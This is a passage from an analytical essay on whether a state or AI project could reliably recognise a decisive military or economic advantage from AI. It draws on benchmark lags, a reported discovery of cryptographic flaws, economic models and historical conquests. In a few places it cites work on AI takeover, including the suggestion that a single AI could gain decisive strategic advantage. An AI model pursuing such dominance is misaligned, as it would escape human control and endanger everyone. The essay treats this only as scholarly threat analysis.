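| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
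| *How far behind are open models?*, nine benchmarks | Various, with public questions | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, eight benchmarks | Various, with private questions | 8–10 months |

The estimated gap ranges from three to ten months, depending on the test. The difference between results on public and private questions is the most troubling, because developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes the model look better than it is. For an actor interested in military power, the cybersecurity figures are probably more relevant than the general ones, and they show a larger gap. None of these tests measures the ability to find submarines or design interceptors.

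Ranking the models gives a different impression again. The programmer Simon Willison reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese model that Raschka puts 93 days behind, scored 55 on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis. Only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 58, while the best models from OpenAI and Google had 53. Kimi could be second in the world and still three months behind, because the lag counts from the day the first closed model reached Kimi's score, whichever company made it. An American official with Raschka's figure would see a comfortable lead, while one who knew only how OpenAI's model compared with Kimi would think that China had overtaken the United States.

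A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability unless one knows how fast models are improving. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means they can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as the lagging models can. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same lag would mean tasks 4.6 times as long. An actor's lead in ability could therefore grow while its lead in months stayed constant or even shrank.

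### What published models leave out

A rival's best published model shows only the minimum the rival can do, because the rival may have better models it has not released. An actor that compares its own best internal model with that published model therefore learns the largest lead it could have. To claim a decisive advantage, it would need to know the smallest lead it could have, which published models cannot show.

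Suppose an actor's best internal model is nine months ahead of anything its rival has released. If the rival's unreleased models are two months better than its published ones, the actor leads by seven months. If they are eight months better, it leads by one month. A spy might discover how good the unreleased models are, but the actor cannot learn this by testing the published ones.

Even the upper limit on the actor's lead is uncertain. If the rival's published model learned the answers to public test questions, its real ability is lower than its score, and the lead could be larger than the comparison suggests. Outsiders are in a worse position than either competitor because they can compare only published models. Both sides hold back an unknown amount, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the one outsiders see.

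Open-weight models are also an imperfect measure of a country's AI capabilities. Raschka puts Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 177 days behind the frontier, nearly twice as far as Kimi. That gap depends on which companies choose to give their models away, so it doesn't show whether the United States trails China. A government that wanted to hide its progress could have its companies release only older models, or none.

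### The weaknesses that two companies found

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly reported that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found them in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They did not name the algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

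A secret way into widely used cryptography is close to what writers on decisive advantage have in mind, because it could expose a rival's communications without the rival knowing. Before either company heard about the other's work, it might have thought that only it had such a secret. It would have been wrong, at least in the broad sense that the other company had also found weaknesses, though it is unclear from the statement whether they were the same ones.

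Finding a weakness is evidence that other people can find it too. Suppose a laboratory thinks a weakness is equally likely to be easy or hard to find. If it is easy, each comparable laboratory has a 50% chance of having found it, and if it is hard, each has a 2% chance. Before finding the weakness, the laboratory should estimate a 26% chance that a particular competitor has found it. Once the laboratory finds it, there is about a 96% chance that the weakness is easy to find, and about a 48% chance that the competitor has found it too. With three comparable competitors, there is an 84% chance that at least one has found it.

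The competitors' silence is weak evidence that they have found no such weakness, because a competitor that found one would also keep quiet. If it would stay silent 95% of the time, its silence lowers the 48% probability only to 47%.

The numbers above are based on the assumption that the laboratories are equally able, so they don't cover a laboratory that found the weakness because its model was better and whose rivals are unlikely to follow soon. The discovery alone doesn't show which situation a laboratory is in. The laboratory could learn more by giving the same problem to its own older models. If its model from nine months ago can find the weakness, any rival less than nine months behind probably can too. If only its newest model succeeds, the laboratory has better grounds for thinking that it is ahead of the published competition, but it still has no grounds for ruling out an equally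 capable unreleased model at a rival.

Two companies succeeded separately, which suggests that laboratories at about their level had become able to find the weaknesses. This is weaker evidence about China, since Anthropic and OpenAI work in the same country with similar methods and are both near the front. The companies seem to have drawn a cautious conclusion, since they warn in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs" and don't claim that nobody else has the findings. If the two companies found different weaknesses, each had missed something that could be used against its own systems, which is a further problem for anyone who hopes to exploit such a weakness.

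Whether the discovery leads to power is even less certain. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports on two American government notices of 2 December. In one, the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In the other, three agencies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. They may be compatible, since a threat can be significant without being immediate, but officials briefed on the findings still left it unclear how much the findings mattered.

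The holder of such a secret also faces the choice Green and Long describe between using a capability and revealing it. The US government called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards that rest on different mathematics and, according to the companies, do not share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027. Rivals can read the same advice and adopt the same standards. The government could hardly protect US networks without telling everyone else to do the same, so any advantage the discoveries gave began to shrink when the warning came out.

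### Rivals slightly behind

In cryptography, a small lead might matter a lot for a short time. Whether a small lead in general ability would matter as much is one of the main disagreements about AI and dominance. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum number the levels of AI ability, starting with today's as level 1. They think it more plausible that no single level gives its owner a decisive advantage over everyone with weaker AI. An actor at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. They suggest that people who favour racing imagine there is a level that gives a decisive advantage even over a rival just one level below.

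If they are right, a demonstration that a new system could defeat today's armies proves much less than it seems to, because the rival in an actual contest will have whatever AI it has built, copied or stolen by then. A lag of three to seven months might leave it only slightly behind.

They also argue that the gap is likely to stay small, because followers can train their models on the outputs of the leader's (distillation) or steal the leader's model outright. They rate AI companies' security at two or three on a five-level scale, where the highest level can withstand a determined effort by a well-resourced state. They accept that the argument could fail if AI systems find better training algorithms, which then produce AI systems that find still better ones. In that case the leader might gain many levels of capability before anyone could copy the first.

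A result from Epoch AI supports their scepticism in the case of cyberattacks. The makers of the Firefox browser publish the code that fixes a security flaw before the fix reaches users. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model six or seven months behind the closed ones on cybersecurity, turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks worked because users had not yet received the fixes, and someone else having a better model would not have changed that. An actor with the world's best hacking model may therefore still be vulnerable to attacks by weaker ones.

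In some contests, such as finding a hidden submarine before it fires or repairing a network faster than an enemy can break into it, the better system might win nearly every time even if its lead were small. Nobody has measured how much a lead of one month or ten changes the chance of winning such a contest, and a benchmark can't show it.

### RAND's model of a lasting economic lead

A small lead could also grow. Sytsma built a model to find out when an early lead in artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do all the work people do, would fade and when it would feed on itself. The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in technology, in how widely they use AI, and in computing hardware. Two equations do most of the work when hardware is plentiful and any initial advantage has worn off:

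change in technology gap per year = λ × technology gap + β × deployment gap

change in deployment gap per year = ρ × technology gap + δ × deployment gap

Each gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the two economies. A negative λ means the follower tends to catch up through imitation, and at −0.14 the technology gap would halve in about five years if nothing else affected it. A positive λ means better AI speeds up the next round of AI research, so the gap widens by itself. β measures how much the leader learns from using AI widely, and ρ measures how strongly better technology encourages wider use. δ, which is always negative in the model, measures how fast the follower catches up in use.

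Even if both gaps tend to close on their own, the lead grows when β × ρ is greater than λ × δ. For example, if λ and δ are both −0.2, their product is 0.04. The lead then fades if β and ρ are both 0.1, since their product is 0.01, but grows if both are 0.3, since their product is 0.09. When hardware is scarce, a similar loop can run through investment, in which the richer economy buys more computers, uses more AI and becomes richer still.

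The result depends on these numbers, and for most of them there is little or no data.

| Input | Range in the simulations | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of income | 0.3 | Long-run economic statistics |
| λ, technology gap closing or widening by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 | How fast past research lost its value, at the low end; estimates for automated AI research, at the high end |
| δ, deployment gap closing | −0.36 to −0.09 | Spread of smartphones |
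| Response of hardware investment to a lead in income | 0.003 to 0.1 | Current cloud spending, up to a wartime-scale effort |
| β and ρ, the learning effects | 0 to 1 each | No precedent |
| Output of AI compared with human labour | 1 to 16 times | Speculation about longer hours and greater efficiency |

Sytsma ran 4,000 twenty-year simulations, drawing every uncertain input at random from its range. The leader started 3, 6, 12 or 24 months ahead, and capital moved either quickly or slowly. In about a fifth of the runs, the lead faded whatever the size of the head start. In 2,024 runs, about half, the leader's income grew to a hundred times the follower's. A longer head start made little difference to whether the gap kept growing, but it made a hundredfold gap more common. With fast-moving capital, the share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap rose from 46% for a three-month head start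 to 62% for a two-year one.

Sytsma warns against treating the results as forecasts, and these shares should not be read as probabilities because one input, λ, largely determines them. The simulations draw λ uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it is positive in about five runs out of eight, and in those runs the model's equations guarantee that the gap keeps growing. Of the 2,024 extreme results, 1,942 came from runs with a positive λ. About 78% of the positive-λ runs ended in an extreme result, compared with roughly 5% of the negative-λ runs. Whether an early lead becomes overwhelming therefore depends mainly on whether AI progress feeds on itself more strongly than rivals can copy it, which the simulations assume rather than test.

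Sytsma derives the upper end of 0.50 from a published estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months. The calculation assumes that automated research would make this four times as fast, that half of the progress matters for the economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays out of the follower's reach. If only a tenth of the speed-up stayed out of reach, the upper end would be about 0.21, and λ would be positive in 41% of runs instead of 63%.

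The measured gaps between models do not show whether λ is positive today, and some seem to be widening while others narrow. Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models at about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026, which looks like a widening gap. AISI found that the lag in cybersecurity narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. In Mozilla's data, the length of task that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 for closed models, and if both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. None of these figures compares two economies, and even a clearly widening gap could come from heavier spending or wider use while λ was negative.

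Sytsma rightly recommends tracking the strength of these feedback loops rather than the size of the lead on a given day. But waiting for clear evidence can mean acting too late. In the simulations, a follower that restricted the leader's technology and hardware once the income gap reached fivefold avoided the hundredfold gap in 68% of cases when λ was negative, but in only 6% when it was positive. A leader would face the same problem from the other side, since it would want to know early whether its lead would last.

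The model also assumes that AGI can replace human labour completely, that it works reliably and that nobody loses control of it. It leaves out alliances and war. Runs with a positive λ took about ten years on average to reach the hundredfold gap, which would give a nuclear-armed follower plenty of time to notice. Sytsma calls the step from economic dominance to political or military dominance an open question.

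### Perceived and actual effectiveness

Military power depends on people as well as machines, and people can overrate or underrate a machine. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) describes three stages that a new technology often goes through. Early on, users trust it more than its performance justifies and stop checking for errors, a habit known as automation bias. After some disappointments they trust it too little, even though it keeps improving. With enough experience, their expectations come to match what it can do, which Horowitz calls calibration.

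He gives examples of both errors. In 2003 the American Patriot air-defence system misidentified friendly aircraft, and operators who trusted it fired on their own side. In the American Civil War, Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loading and repeating rifles that were already reliable, which probably made their army fight worse. In an experiment he cites, people with a very good but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one, because they missed events the aid failed to flag and followed its advice when other evidence contradicted it.

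An actor in the early stage is likely to claim a decisive advantage that it doesn't have. In the middle stage, it might have one and not believe it. The actor can't easily tell which stage it is in, because that depends on whether it overestimates or underestimates the technology, and it doesn't know how the weapon would perform in a major war. Experience corrects such errors only for tasks that people perform often, and a disarming strike is not one of them.

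Horowitz presents the stages as a simplification, and some technologies, such as DVD players, improved so steadily that expectations never ran far ahead. Experts have also underestimated AI, so scepticism about a new system is no more reliable than enthusiasm. He cites a 2017 survey in which AI researchers expected, on average, that an algorithm would be able to do mathematical research in about 45 years. Nine years later, unreleased models were exposing weaknesses in the mathematics behind widely used cryptography.

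He also argues that leadership in a technology is "less than half the battle" in turning it into military power. The countries that gain most from technological change are usually those that work out how to organise, train and fight with it. "Less than half" is a judgement drawn from history, not a measurement. But if it is roughly right, an actor that knew the exact gap between its models and its rival's would still lack most of the information it needed to tell whether its lead was decisive.

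### Two sides reading the same scores

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". Assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong, so governments are likely to disagree about how it affects the balance of power. One side could also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other has already compromised its systems in a secret cyberattack. Both might then go to war expecting to win.

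Two of these authors also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the papers don't independently support each other. Missiles were also hard to count during the missile-gap scare, but each needed a large launch site that satellites could eventually photograph. A trained model is a file that its owners can copy as often as they like, and the number of copies running depends on the available computers. Outsiders can estimate how many chips a country has and spot its larger data centres, but they can't see from above which models the chips are running or how good those models are.

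The disagreement that Rendall and colleagues expect could arise even if both governments trusted the same benchmarks, because each knows about its own unreleased models but sees only the other's published ones. Suppose that America's published models are three months ahead of China's, and that each country also has unreleased models five months ahead of its published ones. If each government compared its own best model with the other's best published one, Washington would think it was eight months ahead and Beijing would think it was two months ahead. The true American lead would be three months. Each government could allow for the other's unreleased models, but it would have to guess how many months ahead of the published ones they were.

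## The case that a large enough lead could be recognised

A government that has to guess how good its rival's secret models are cannot measure its lead exactly, but it may not need to if the lead is large enough. If its own models were ten years ahead, it would hardly matter whether the rival was hiding two months of progress or eight. Writers who expect AI to produce a decisive advantage rely heavily on this idea.

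### Margins that absorb errors

An actor can test its lead by comparing its lowest estimate of its own strength with its highest estimate of the rival's. If it still wins comfortably, it can stop refining the figures. In both Lanchester's law and the missile calculations of Bunn and Tsipis, the result holds under such estimates once one side is far enough ahead.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggests a scale for such leads in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He borrows the Elo ratings that chess organisations give to players, and guesses that Germany in 1939 stood about 400 points above Poland. On this scale the chance of winning depends only on the lead:

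chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead/400))

The table shows what happens if an actor overestimates its lead by 400 points, an error as large as the gap between Germany and Poland.

| Estimated lead | Chance of winning if the estimate is right | Chance if the true lead is 400 points smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 91% | 50% |
| 800 | 99% | 91% |
| 1,200 | 99.9% | 99% |
| 1,600 | 99.99% | 99.9% |

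If a player's Elo lead is overestimated by 400 points, a supposed 400-point favourite is actually evenly matched with its opponent, but a supposed 1,200-point favourite's expected score falls by less than one percentage point. An actor with the larger lead could therefore be badly wrong about its rival and still be right that it would win.

But chess ratings summarise many recorded games, and countries have no such record. The actor still has to find out whether its lead is 1,200 points or 400. The formula also assumes that everybody can be ranked on one scale. That assumption fails for Marshall's three countries, because each could beat one of the others and lose to the third.

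An actor could measure part of its lead by testing its systems against its own forces. Suppose American submarines are quieter than any Russian or Chinese ones. If a new tracking network found every American submarine at sea for a year, while the crews did all they could to escape, it would have passed a harder test than tracking noisier boats in the open ocean. Washington could likewise fire its interceptors at its own best missiles. These tests are better evidence than trials against copies of a rival's equipment, because a copy includes only what the actor already knows, while its own crews can surprise it. But they show how the systems would perform against a rival only if the rival's forces are a worse version of the actor's own. A year of finding American boats in the open ocean would be little evidence that the network could find a Russian boat under the Arctic ice.

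### Decades of progress in a few years

In *the free world must prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner explains where such a margin might come from. He argues that billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human ones, could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade if they worked on weapons. On his account, a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could therefore become a lead of decades in weapons. He illustrates a gap of decades with the 1991 Gulf War, in which the coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of a few months might be enough if AI research accelerated very sharply.

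Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow progress. He replies that a decisive advantage does not require godlike advances, since the coalition won the 1991 Gulf War with better sights, sensors and guided bombs. This is the best part of his argument, because it relies on ordinary engineering done very quickly. His claim that the Iraqis matched or outnumbered the coalition is less convincing, since it rests on the inflated troop counts that also misled forecasters in 1991.

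He then extends the argument to nuclear weapons. Better sensors would find the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones would sabotage the rival's forces from inside, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He cites Iran's 2024 attack on Israel, in which the defenders stopped 99% of about 300 missiles, as a sign of what better defences can do. That rate is excellent in a conventional war, but against 300 nuclear warheads it would let through three, which could destroy three cities.

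With thousands of interceptors for each missile, ordinary misses would hardly matter. If every interceptor had an even chance of hitting and the misses were independent, ten per missile would let through about one missile in a thousand, and twenty about one in a million. The remaining danger would come from weapons that the interceptors never engage, such as a nuclear torpedo or a warhead that the sensors mistake for a decoy, and building more interceptors would not reduce it.

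Aschenbrenner also expects AI to invent kinds of weapon that nobody can yet imagine. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* points out that, almost by definition, nobody can predict what such "wonder-weapons" would look like, and argues that there would still be limits to what military power can achieve politically. Nobody can include an unimagined weapon in an estimate, but its owner could test it once it was invented, so the prospect of such weapons gives more reason to expect recognition later than to claim an advantage now. In another chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner calls the error bars on what superintelligence could do "extremely large".

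His policy nevertheless requires both governments to recognise, before any contest, who would win. He wants the United States to offer China a deal "if and when it becomes clear" that America will win, and he expects China to accept because its leaders will know that they have lost. He does not describe the evidence that would persuade either government. Amadori and colleagues observe that people who hope for such a victory by democracies generally don't predict it with confidence, but treat staying ahead as a goal.

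*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blogger's review of how Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 predictions had fared, finds him more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. An actor trying to recognise its own lead should also expect to judge computing and energy better than politics, because it can plan its own data centres but has to guess what other governments will do.

### Conquerors and their allies

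Aschenbrenner's other historical evidence comes from the sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec empire with about 500 Spaniards, Francisco Pizarro conquered the Inca empire with about 300, and Afonso de Albuquerque came to dominate the Indian Ocean with about 1,000 Portuguese. Aschenbrenner attributes their success to better technology and greater strategic and diplomatic cunning, not godlike power. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors also compare a country that alone possessed superintelligence to the conquistadors. Advocates of the margin argument favour these cases because the invaders were so few that their other advantages must have been enormous.

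Kokotajlo, who wrote AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, notes that Cortés's force grew as he marched inland because he gained local allies who resented Aztec rule. *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* describes conquest as a largely diplomatic process in which each victory brings in allies for the next battle. On this account, Cortés had no overwhelming advantage to measure when he landed in 1519. The Aztecs drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlán, in 1520, inflicting heavy losses, and he took the city the following year with tens of thousands of allied warriors.

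People also remember successful expeditions better than failed ones. In April 1521, less than four months before Tenochtitlán fell, Ferdinand Magellan attacked the island of Mactan in the Philippines with about 50 men. He told a friendly local ruler to stay in his boats and watch how Europeans fought, and the islanders killed him. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched inland through Florida with about 300 men, as many as Pizarro had, and only four reached Mexico. Both expeditions had steel and guns, and both leaders were confident. The confidence of Cortés and Pizarro is therefore poor evidence that they knew they would win.

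Judging how far to trust such confidence would require a count of every expedition whose leaders expected to win, including those that vanished. Arreguin-Toft's record of later wars is the nearest thing to such a count in this debate. In more than a quarter of those wars, the side with at least five times the material power failed to win. The record does not separate the sides that felt sure of winning from the rest, so it cannot give the failure rate of confident attackers. But it includes failures, which a list of famous conquests leaves out.

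### Kokotajlo's thirty-year leads

Kokotajlo's 2019 essay relies less on individual conquests. He claims that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it was thirty years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for instance, were obsolete by 1860, once navies had iron-hulled steamships. He rates the Germany of 1939 about 400 points above the whole world of 1910.

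Kokotajlo then supposes, following the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that AI will make the future resemble the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. A lead of 0.3 to 3 years would then be equivalent to the thirty-year lead that would once have been decisive, and a leading AI project might plausibly be that far ahead. Kokotajlo put the chance at 30% or more that, even in this gradual scenario, one project or one AI would become able to gain a decisive advantage.

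Kokotajlo argues that a project could take the lead without out-inventing the rest of the world, contrary to a common objection. In his simple model, every project can use all public discoveries as well as the ones it keeps secret, so the project with the most secrets is ahead of every other project, even if the others together discover far more. He doubts that leaks would speed up as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, and still needed four more years to build its own.

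Some months later, Kokotajlo found a mistake in this argument. He had confused a lead measured in discoveries with a lead measured in time. If a laggard gains 100 discoveries a year and the leader has 300 that nobody else has, the laggard needs three years to catch up. If research then speeds up tenfold, the laggard gains 1,000 a year and can make up the same 300 in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need a lead of 3,000 discoveries.

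Kokotajlo compared the two projects to cars accelerating onto a motorway with a strong wind behind both, where the wind stands for public research. The distance between the cars may grow a little, but the gap in seconds shrinks. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead through the acceleration would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century, unless the leader did a large share of the research itself. He withdrew the argument but kept part of the conclusion, and still thought that a single company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research when the acceleration began would probably gain a decisive advantage.

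His rule for how long a lead has to be still holds after the correction, but it is hard to apply in advance because a country could know exactly how long its lead was without knowing how fast progress would be. If progress were 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, the country would need a lead of less than four months, so a seven-month lead would be more than enough. If progress were only ten times faster, it would need 36 months.

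The rule may also have stopped working once rivals had large nuclear arsenals. The United States of 2020 would presumably have beaten any army of 1990 in a conventional battle. But it had 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, and the Soviet Union of 1990 had more than 30,000 nuclear warheads.

### AI as a strategic adviser

If an actor's lead is too small to make its uncertainty irrelevant, AI might reduce that uncertainty. An AI system could combine satellite images, intercepted signals and shipping records to track a rival's forces hour by hour, and simulate how the rival would respond to an attack. In her chapter of a RAND collection written with colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps imagines advanced AI modelling the domestic effects of a blockade, the economic cost of sanctions to the country imposing them, and the chance that a conflict would escalate through proxies.

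Such an adviser could be much better than a human staff at finding ways for the rival to escape defeat. It could play the rival in millions of simulated wars and try options that no officer had considered. If it was very good at this, its failure to find an escape would be stronger evidence that the lead was decisive than a human team's failure.

The actor can check the tracking part of this work against each day's photographs, but it cannot similarly check a prediction that the rival's leader will surrender. As an example of recent AI progress, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) cites Levent Alpöge's 2026 proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, an extension of a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so nobody has to trust its author's judgement. A general has no such way to check an argument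 that no enemy submarine would fire.

A computer could check part of the general's argument. An AI might prove that a given search plan will find all the rival's launchers if there are no more than 200 and each moves within certain limits. The proof would be certain, but the general's claim would still be uncertain, because the rival could be hiding more launchers and their crews could go beyond the limits.

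Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. METR, which evaluates AI models, found a similar divide, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

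None of these tasks was military, and the models are improving quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report METR's conclusion that abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure. Better models may well write papers that reviewers accept, but a strategic forecast is harder to judge. Reviewers can read a paper, repeat its experiments and reject it, whereas the only way to test a forecast of a disarming strike is to carry out the strike. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), Jake Taylor, who runs an AI company and helped to set up the US government's centre for testing AI, argues that the capacity to check AI systems is falling behind what they can do. He calls this general problem "verification asymmetry".

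Even where people can check the answers, high average accuracy can hide lapses on easy questions. Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models simple problems in groups of four related questions. The best five models answered 96–98% of individual questions correctly, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a group. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which is a worry if AI is to count launchers in photographs. A system built for that purpose would probably do better, and its owner could measure how much better.

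### Kreps on clarity after arrival

Kreps is optimistic for a different reason. She thinks the most dangerous period is the "pre-AGI zone", when governments know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. A state that can't tell whether a rival's project is defensive will assume the worst and build up its own forces, and it may come to think that attacking now is safer than falling behind. She recommends moving through this period faster and more openly. Once AGI exists, governments could use it to forecast the consequences of their actions, and they would misread one another less often.

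If she is right, an actor that can't recognise a decisive advantage today might recognise one after AGI arrives. Early Cold War history gives her some support. American fears of a missile gap collapsed in 1961, when satellite photographs replaced guesses. Drexler is far more doubtful that anyone could be confident of winning, but he also grants that a large enough gap might become clear.

But Kreps's example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The atomic bomb existed throughout those years without ending the ambiguity, and the United States learned how few missiles the Soviet Union had only after building separate surveillance technology. AGI could be both the weapon and the surveillance technology, which is the strongest reason to think it would differ from the bomb. It would still need something to observe, though, and a trained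 model is much easier to hide than a launch site.

Kreps deals with this by assuming moderate transparency, in which governments and competing companies could see published test results, how much computing a project uses and what developers disclose about their models. She suggests that hardware audits and measurements of energy use could help. She accepts that a state hoping for a temporary edge might prefer secrecy, and that an open state could then lose out to a secretive one, but she thinks that even rivals want to avoid a catastrophic mistake. Her assumption is reasonable for states that want stability. It is least likely to hold for an actor close to a decisive advantage, because that actor has the most to gain from secrecy.

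Kreps also hopes that states will adopt common rules for running their simulations, so that their forecasts converge. That could prevent wars without making the forecasts accurate. Strongland and Weakville, the two countries in the example, could settle their dispute if both believed that Strongland had an 80% chance of winning, even if the true chance was 50%, and without a war the error would stay hidden. Kreps recognises that shared systems could compound flawed assumptions, especially if governments treat their output as neutral truth. If both sides had consulted similar AI models, their agreement would be weak evidence about who would win.

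### Where recognition is most plausible

A decisive lead is easiest to recognise when the rival is a single state without nuclear weapons. The actor may have used the same weapons in earlier wars, it can watch the rival's factories and imports, and it can still win if it misses a few targets. A large enough lead can then make up for most of its mistakes, though resistance and outside help could still make victory far harder than it expected.

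A large industrial lead would also be visible. Trade and production figures would show one country earning a hundred times as much as another, and satellites would show the richer country's new factories and power stations. These would be good evidence of its wealth and capacity to make weapons, but much weaker evidence that a poorer nuclear state would obey it, as North Korea's case suggests.

| Claimed advantage | What the actor could check beforehand | What would remain in doubt |
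|---|---|---|
| Defeating one state that has no nuclear weapons | Weapons in earlier wars, exercises, the rival's equipment | How long people resist and who helps them |
| Lasting economic superiority | Output, income and computing power over several years | Whether wealth brings obedience |
| Disarming a small nuclear state | Daily tracking of its known launchers | Launchers that no sensor has seen |
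| Disabling a rival's computer networks | Whether secret access works today | Whether it works once the rival is on alert |
| Lasting dominance over every nuclear state | Parts of the plan, separately | Whether the parts work together and nothing retaliates |

Disarming a small nuclear state is the hardest case in which it still seems possible to recognise a decisive lead. A country with a dozen land-based missiles and no submarines would present few targets, and the attacker could track the known ones for years. If the country built all its missiles in one factory that the attacker had watched since it opened, the attacker would also have some grounds for an upper limit on their number. It could still have missed a warhead moved by truck on a cloudy night.

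Secret advantages are harder to assess. An actor with hidden access to a rival's networks can regularly confirm that the access works, but the rival may disconnect those networks as soon as a crisis begins. A new method of persuasion or an unfamiliar weapon would not have been used in earlier wars, and its owner would learn least about how well it works on the people with the most reason to resist.

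Lasting dominance over all nuclear states would probably be the hardest kind of advantage to recognise. The leader would need a wide margin against every one of them at once, even in the kind of conflict each would choose. It would also have to know that none could close the gap later, and a rival's researchers might find a way to do so before their own government knew.

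## How much certainty acting on the advantage would require

An actor that can't be sure it would beat every rival may still have to decide whether to try. The minimum chance of success that would justify trying depends on how good success would be, how bad failure would be, and what the actor expects if it does nothing.

### The threshold

Let W be the value of a successful bid for dominance, L the value of a failed one and S the value of not acting, all on the same scale. If the chance of success is p, acting is worth pW + (1 − p)L on average. This is more than S when p is above the threshold:

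p* = (S − L) / (W − L)

Suppose the leaders of a safe and prosperous state rate dominance at 100, not acting at 60, and a failed disarming strike, after which they would lose their cities, at −900. The threshold is then 960/1,000, or 96%. Multiplying all three numbers by ten would not change the threshold, but rating failure at −100 would lower it to 80%, and rating failure at −9,000 would raise it to 99.6%.

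A failed attempt would leave these leaders 960 worse off than doing nothing, and acting on a real advantage would leave them 40 better off. The possible loss is 24 times the possible gain, so they need odds of at least 24 to one that the advantage is real, which is the 96% threshold. An actor should therefore demand more certainty when the loss from failure is larger relative to the gain from success.

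The 96% applies to the whole claim. If the claim consists of five independent statements, the leaders need to be about 99.2% sure of each. The figure also has to be well calibrated, since advisers who are right only two times in three when they say 96% do not meet the threshold.

### Acting out of fear

The value of not acting depends on a forecast. If the same leaders expect a rival to overtake their country and then dictate terms to it, they might rate not acting at −400. The threshold then falls to 500/1,000, or 50%. They have no new weapons and no new evidence about their rival, yet a gamble that was reckless before now looks reasonable. An actor that fears decline may attack without knowing, or even believing, that it would win, so an attack is poor evidence that the attacker had grounds for confidence.

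The philosopher Simon Goldstein reviews research on such preventive wars in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*. The political scientist Jack Levy argues that the motive for one grows with the expected shift in power and also depends on how the declining state rates its chances if it fights now. A rapid shift makes war more likely because leaders take it as a sign that the rival will end up far ahead, and they have less time to find allies or reach a settlement. Some scholars think Germany went to war in 1914 to stop Russia from growing stronger, and Germany lost.

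One state's fear can also lower the other's threshold. Suppose the safe and prosperous state comes to believe that its frightened rival has a 20% chance of striking first, and considers that outcome as bad as a failed strike of its own. Not acting is now worth 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 900, or −132, and the threshold drops from 96% to about 77%.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments would reason this way about AI today. Most policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, so they do not expect a terrible future if they wait. They also have little reason to think an attack would work, since nobody knows whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's AI programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power. But if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, a government might accept a risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the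 Cuban missile crisis.

Patell and Guest propose lowering that risk through reassurance. A rival certain that America would use its dominance to destroy it might rate not acting at −400, while one that expects to be left alone might rate it at 60. A rival that thinks the two equally likely would rate it at −170, which raises its threshold for acting from 50% to 73%. So a promise of restraint can help even if the rival only half believes it. But an American government with overwhelming power might have different leaders or aims from the one that made the promise.

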